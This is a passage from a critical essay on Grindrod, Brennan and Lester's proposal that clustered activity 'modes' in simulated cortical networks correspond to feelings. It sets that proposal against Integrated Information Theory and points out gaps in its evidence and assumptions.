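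The simplified connections are another reason for caution. Each signal resets the receiving clock to phases that don't depend on its old ones, erasing its previous state. Signals therefore can't add up the way inputs to a neuron can, even when a second arrives before the first has caused the clock to send a signal of its own. Brennan and Grindrod chose this rule for simplicity and warn that it may mislead.

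Their results also show that adding up the columns' phases overstates the network's degrees of freedom. A network of 25 clocks had 125 phases, but its activity had an estimated dimension of only 16 to 18.5. This is partly because the strong resets make each clock repeat the same stretches of activity.

### From modes to feelings

Grindrod and his colleagues propose that modes are feelings, ranging from emotions such as grief to simple sensations such as the blueness of blue. Grindrod argued in 2018 that feelings work like latent variables, the hidden states that determine how a system responds to its inputs. For example, a panicking animal considers fewer interpretations of what it sees and can react faster. In what Grindrod and Brennan call the entwinement hypothesis, stimuli bring about a mode, which then narrows the brain's interpretation of what comes next.

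The clustering experiments don't test the second half of this hypothesis. Each run repeats one kind of stimulus, so the experiments don't show whether an active mode changes the response to a new one. The evolutionary argument also has a gap. Speed could explain why brains have modes, but not why a mode should feel like anything, because the advantage comes from having a hidden state whether or not anything feels it. Grindrod writes that even robots and philosophers' zombies, imaginary creatures physically like humans but without experience, would do best with a range of latent states.

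In 2021, Grindrod and Lester dismissed this last question as a red herring. They argued that what it is like to be in a mental state is simply "the experience of these internal modes being activated", but this uses the word "experience" to explain experience. By 2023, Brennan and Grindrod had conceded in two works, each as first author of one, that an explanatory gap remains, since nobody can be sure that the modes cause the sensations.

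In Grindrod's earlier model, from 2018, a feeling corresponds to a combination of perceived things, such as flames, shouting and a smell of burning. With *m* perceivable things there are 2^*m* combinations, and *m* can grow as a person learns. Grindrod tried to shift the burden of proof by challenging critics to name any aspect of a feeling that the model could not represent. But a system can represent a feeling without having it, just as a black-and-white list of paint codes can represent every colour in a house.

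The account is also vague about which systems are conscious. According to Grindrod and Brennan, any system with the right architecture, neurons and delays will have modes and therefore sensations. Taken literally, this could include their own simulations. IIT would deny that these are conscious, because the computer's physical causal structure differs from the simulated network's. The claim also makes dreamless sleep hard to explain, because a sleeping brain has the same columns and largely the same delays as a waking one, and its neurons still need to recover after firing.

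The simulations do not compare conscious and unconscious states, so the proposal does not yet have evidence connecting modes with consciousness. One test would be to make the simulated neurons behave as they do in deep sleep and repeat the experiment. The perturbational complexity index also depends on stimulating one place and recording the response elsewhere, and in deep sleep that response becomes either local or uniform. If the number of modes fell in the same way, the proposal would have some evidence for the connection.

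### Whether a mode is a unified state

IIT's partitions are meant to establish whether a system is one thing or several, which clusters of responses can't do. Suppose two unconnected networks sit in separate rooms, each with four distinct responses to stimulation and one resting pattern. A researcher who records both as a single system and stimulates one neuron at a time will find eight clusters, four for each room. The clusters may be clear and easily pass the significance test, even though the combined system has no unity and its φ_s is zero.

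Grindrod and Lester avoid this extreme case by building networks in which signals can get from any neuron to any other, which IIT also requires for a positive φ_s. But this is a yes-or-no condition, so two large groups joined by one weak connection in each direction would meet it. The clock networks don't always meet it. In Brennan and Grindrod's network of 25 clocks, one clock sends no signals to the others, so IIT would exclude it from any complex that contained them. The estimates of dimension still include its five phases.

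Grindrod and Brennan say that modes at the same level compete and do not occur together. Ward clustering would give this result even if several patterns were active at once, because it puts each run in exactly one cluster at every level. The result therefore does not show that each moment has a single, definite experience, as IIT's exclusion postulate requires. People also seem able to have more than one feeling at a time, such as enjoying music while having a sore foot.

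The hierarchy of clusters doesn't match the hierarchy of feelings either. In Ward clustering, every small cluster lies wholly inside one large cluster. If the large clusters were emotions and the small ones sensations, each sensation could occur with only one emotion, yet people can see blue when they are happy or sad. One could treat "blue while happy" and "blue while sad" as two small clusters, but then nothing in the hierarchy would represent what they have in common. IIT's cause-effect structures are better suited to representing such feelings, because their components can overlap without one containing the other.

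A mode also depends on comparisons between runs. Whether two responses belong to the same mode can change when a researcher adds more runs, watches different neurons or stops the clustering at another level. Brennan and Grindrod suggest that every level may be valid. This is reasonable for describing data, but an experience presumably doesn't depend on which other experiments somebody has performed. Identifying experiences with modes would require defining modes by the network's dynamics and using clustering only to detect them.

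If someone supplied such a definition, experiments might distinguish the two accounts. Proponents of IIT expect experience to change if connection strengths change, even when the activity stays the same. If an experience is a pattern of firing, as Grindrod and his colleagues propose, the same activity should give the same experience.
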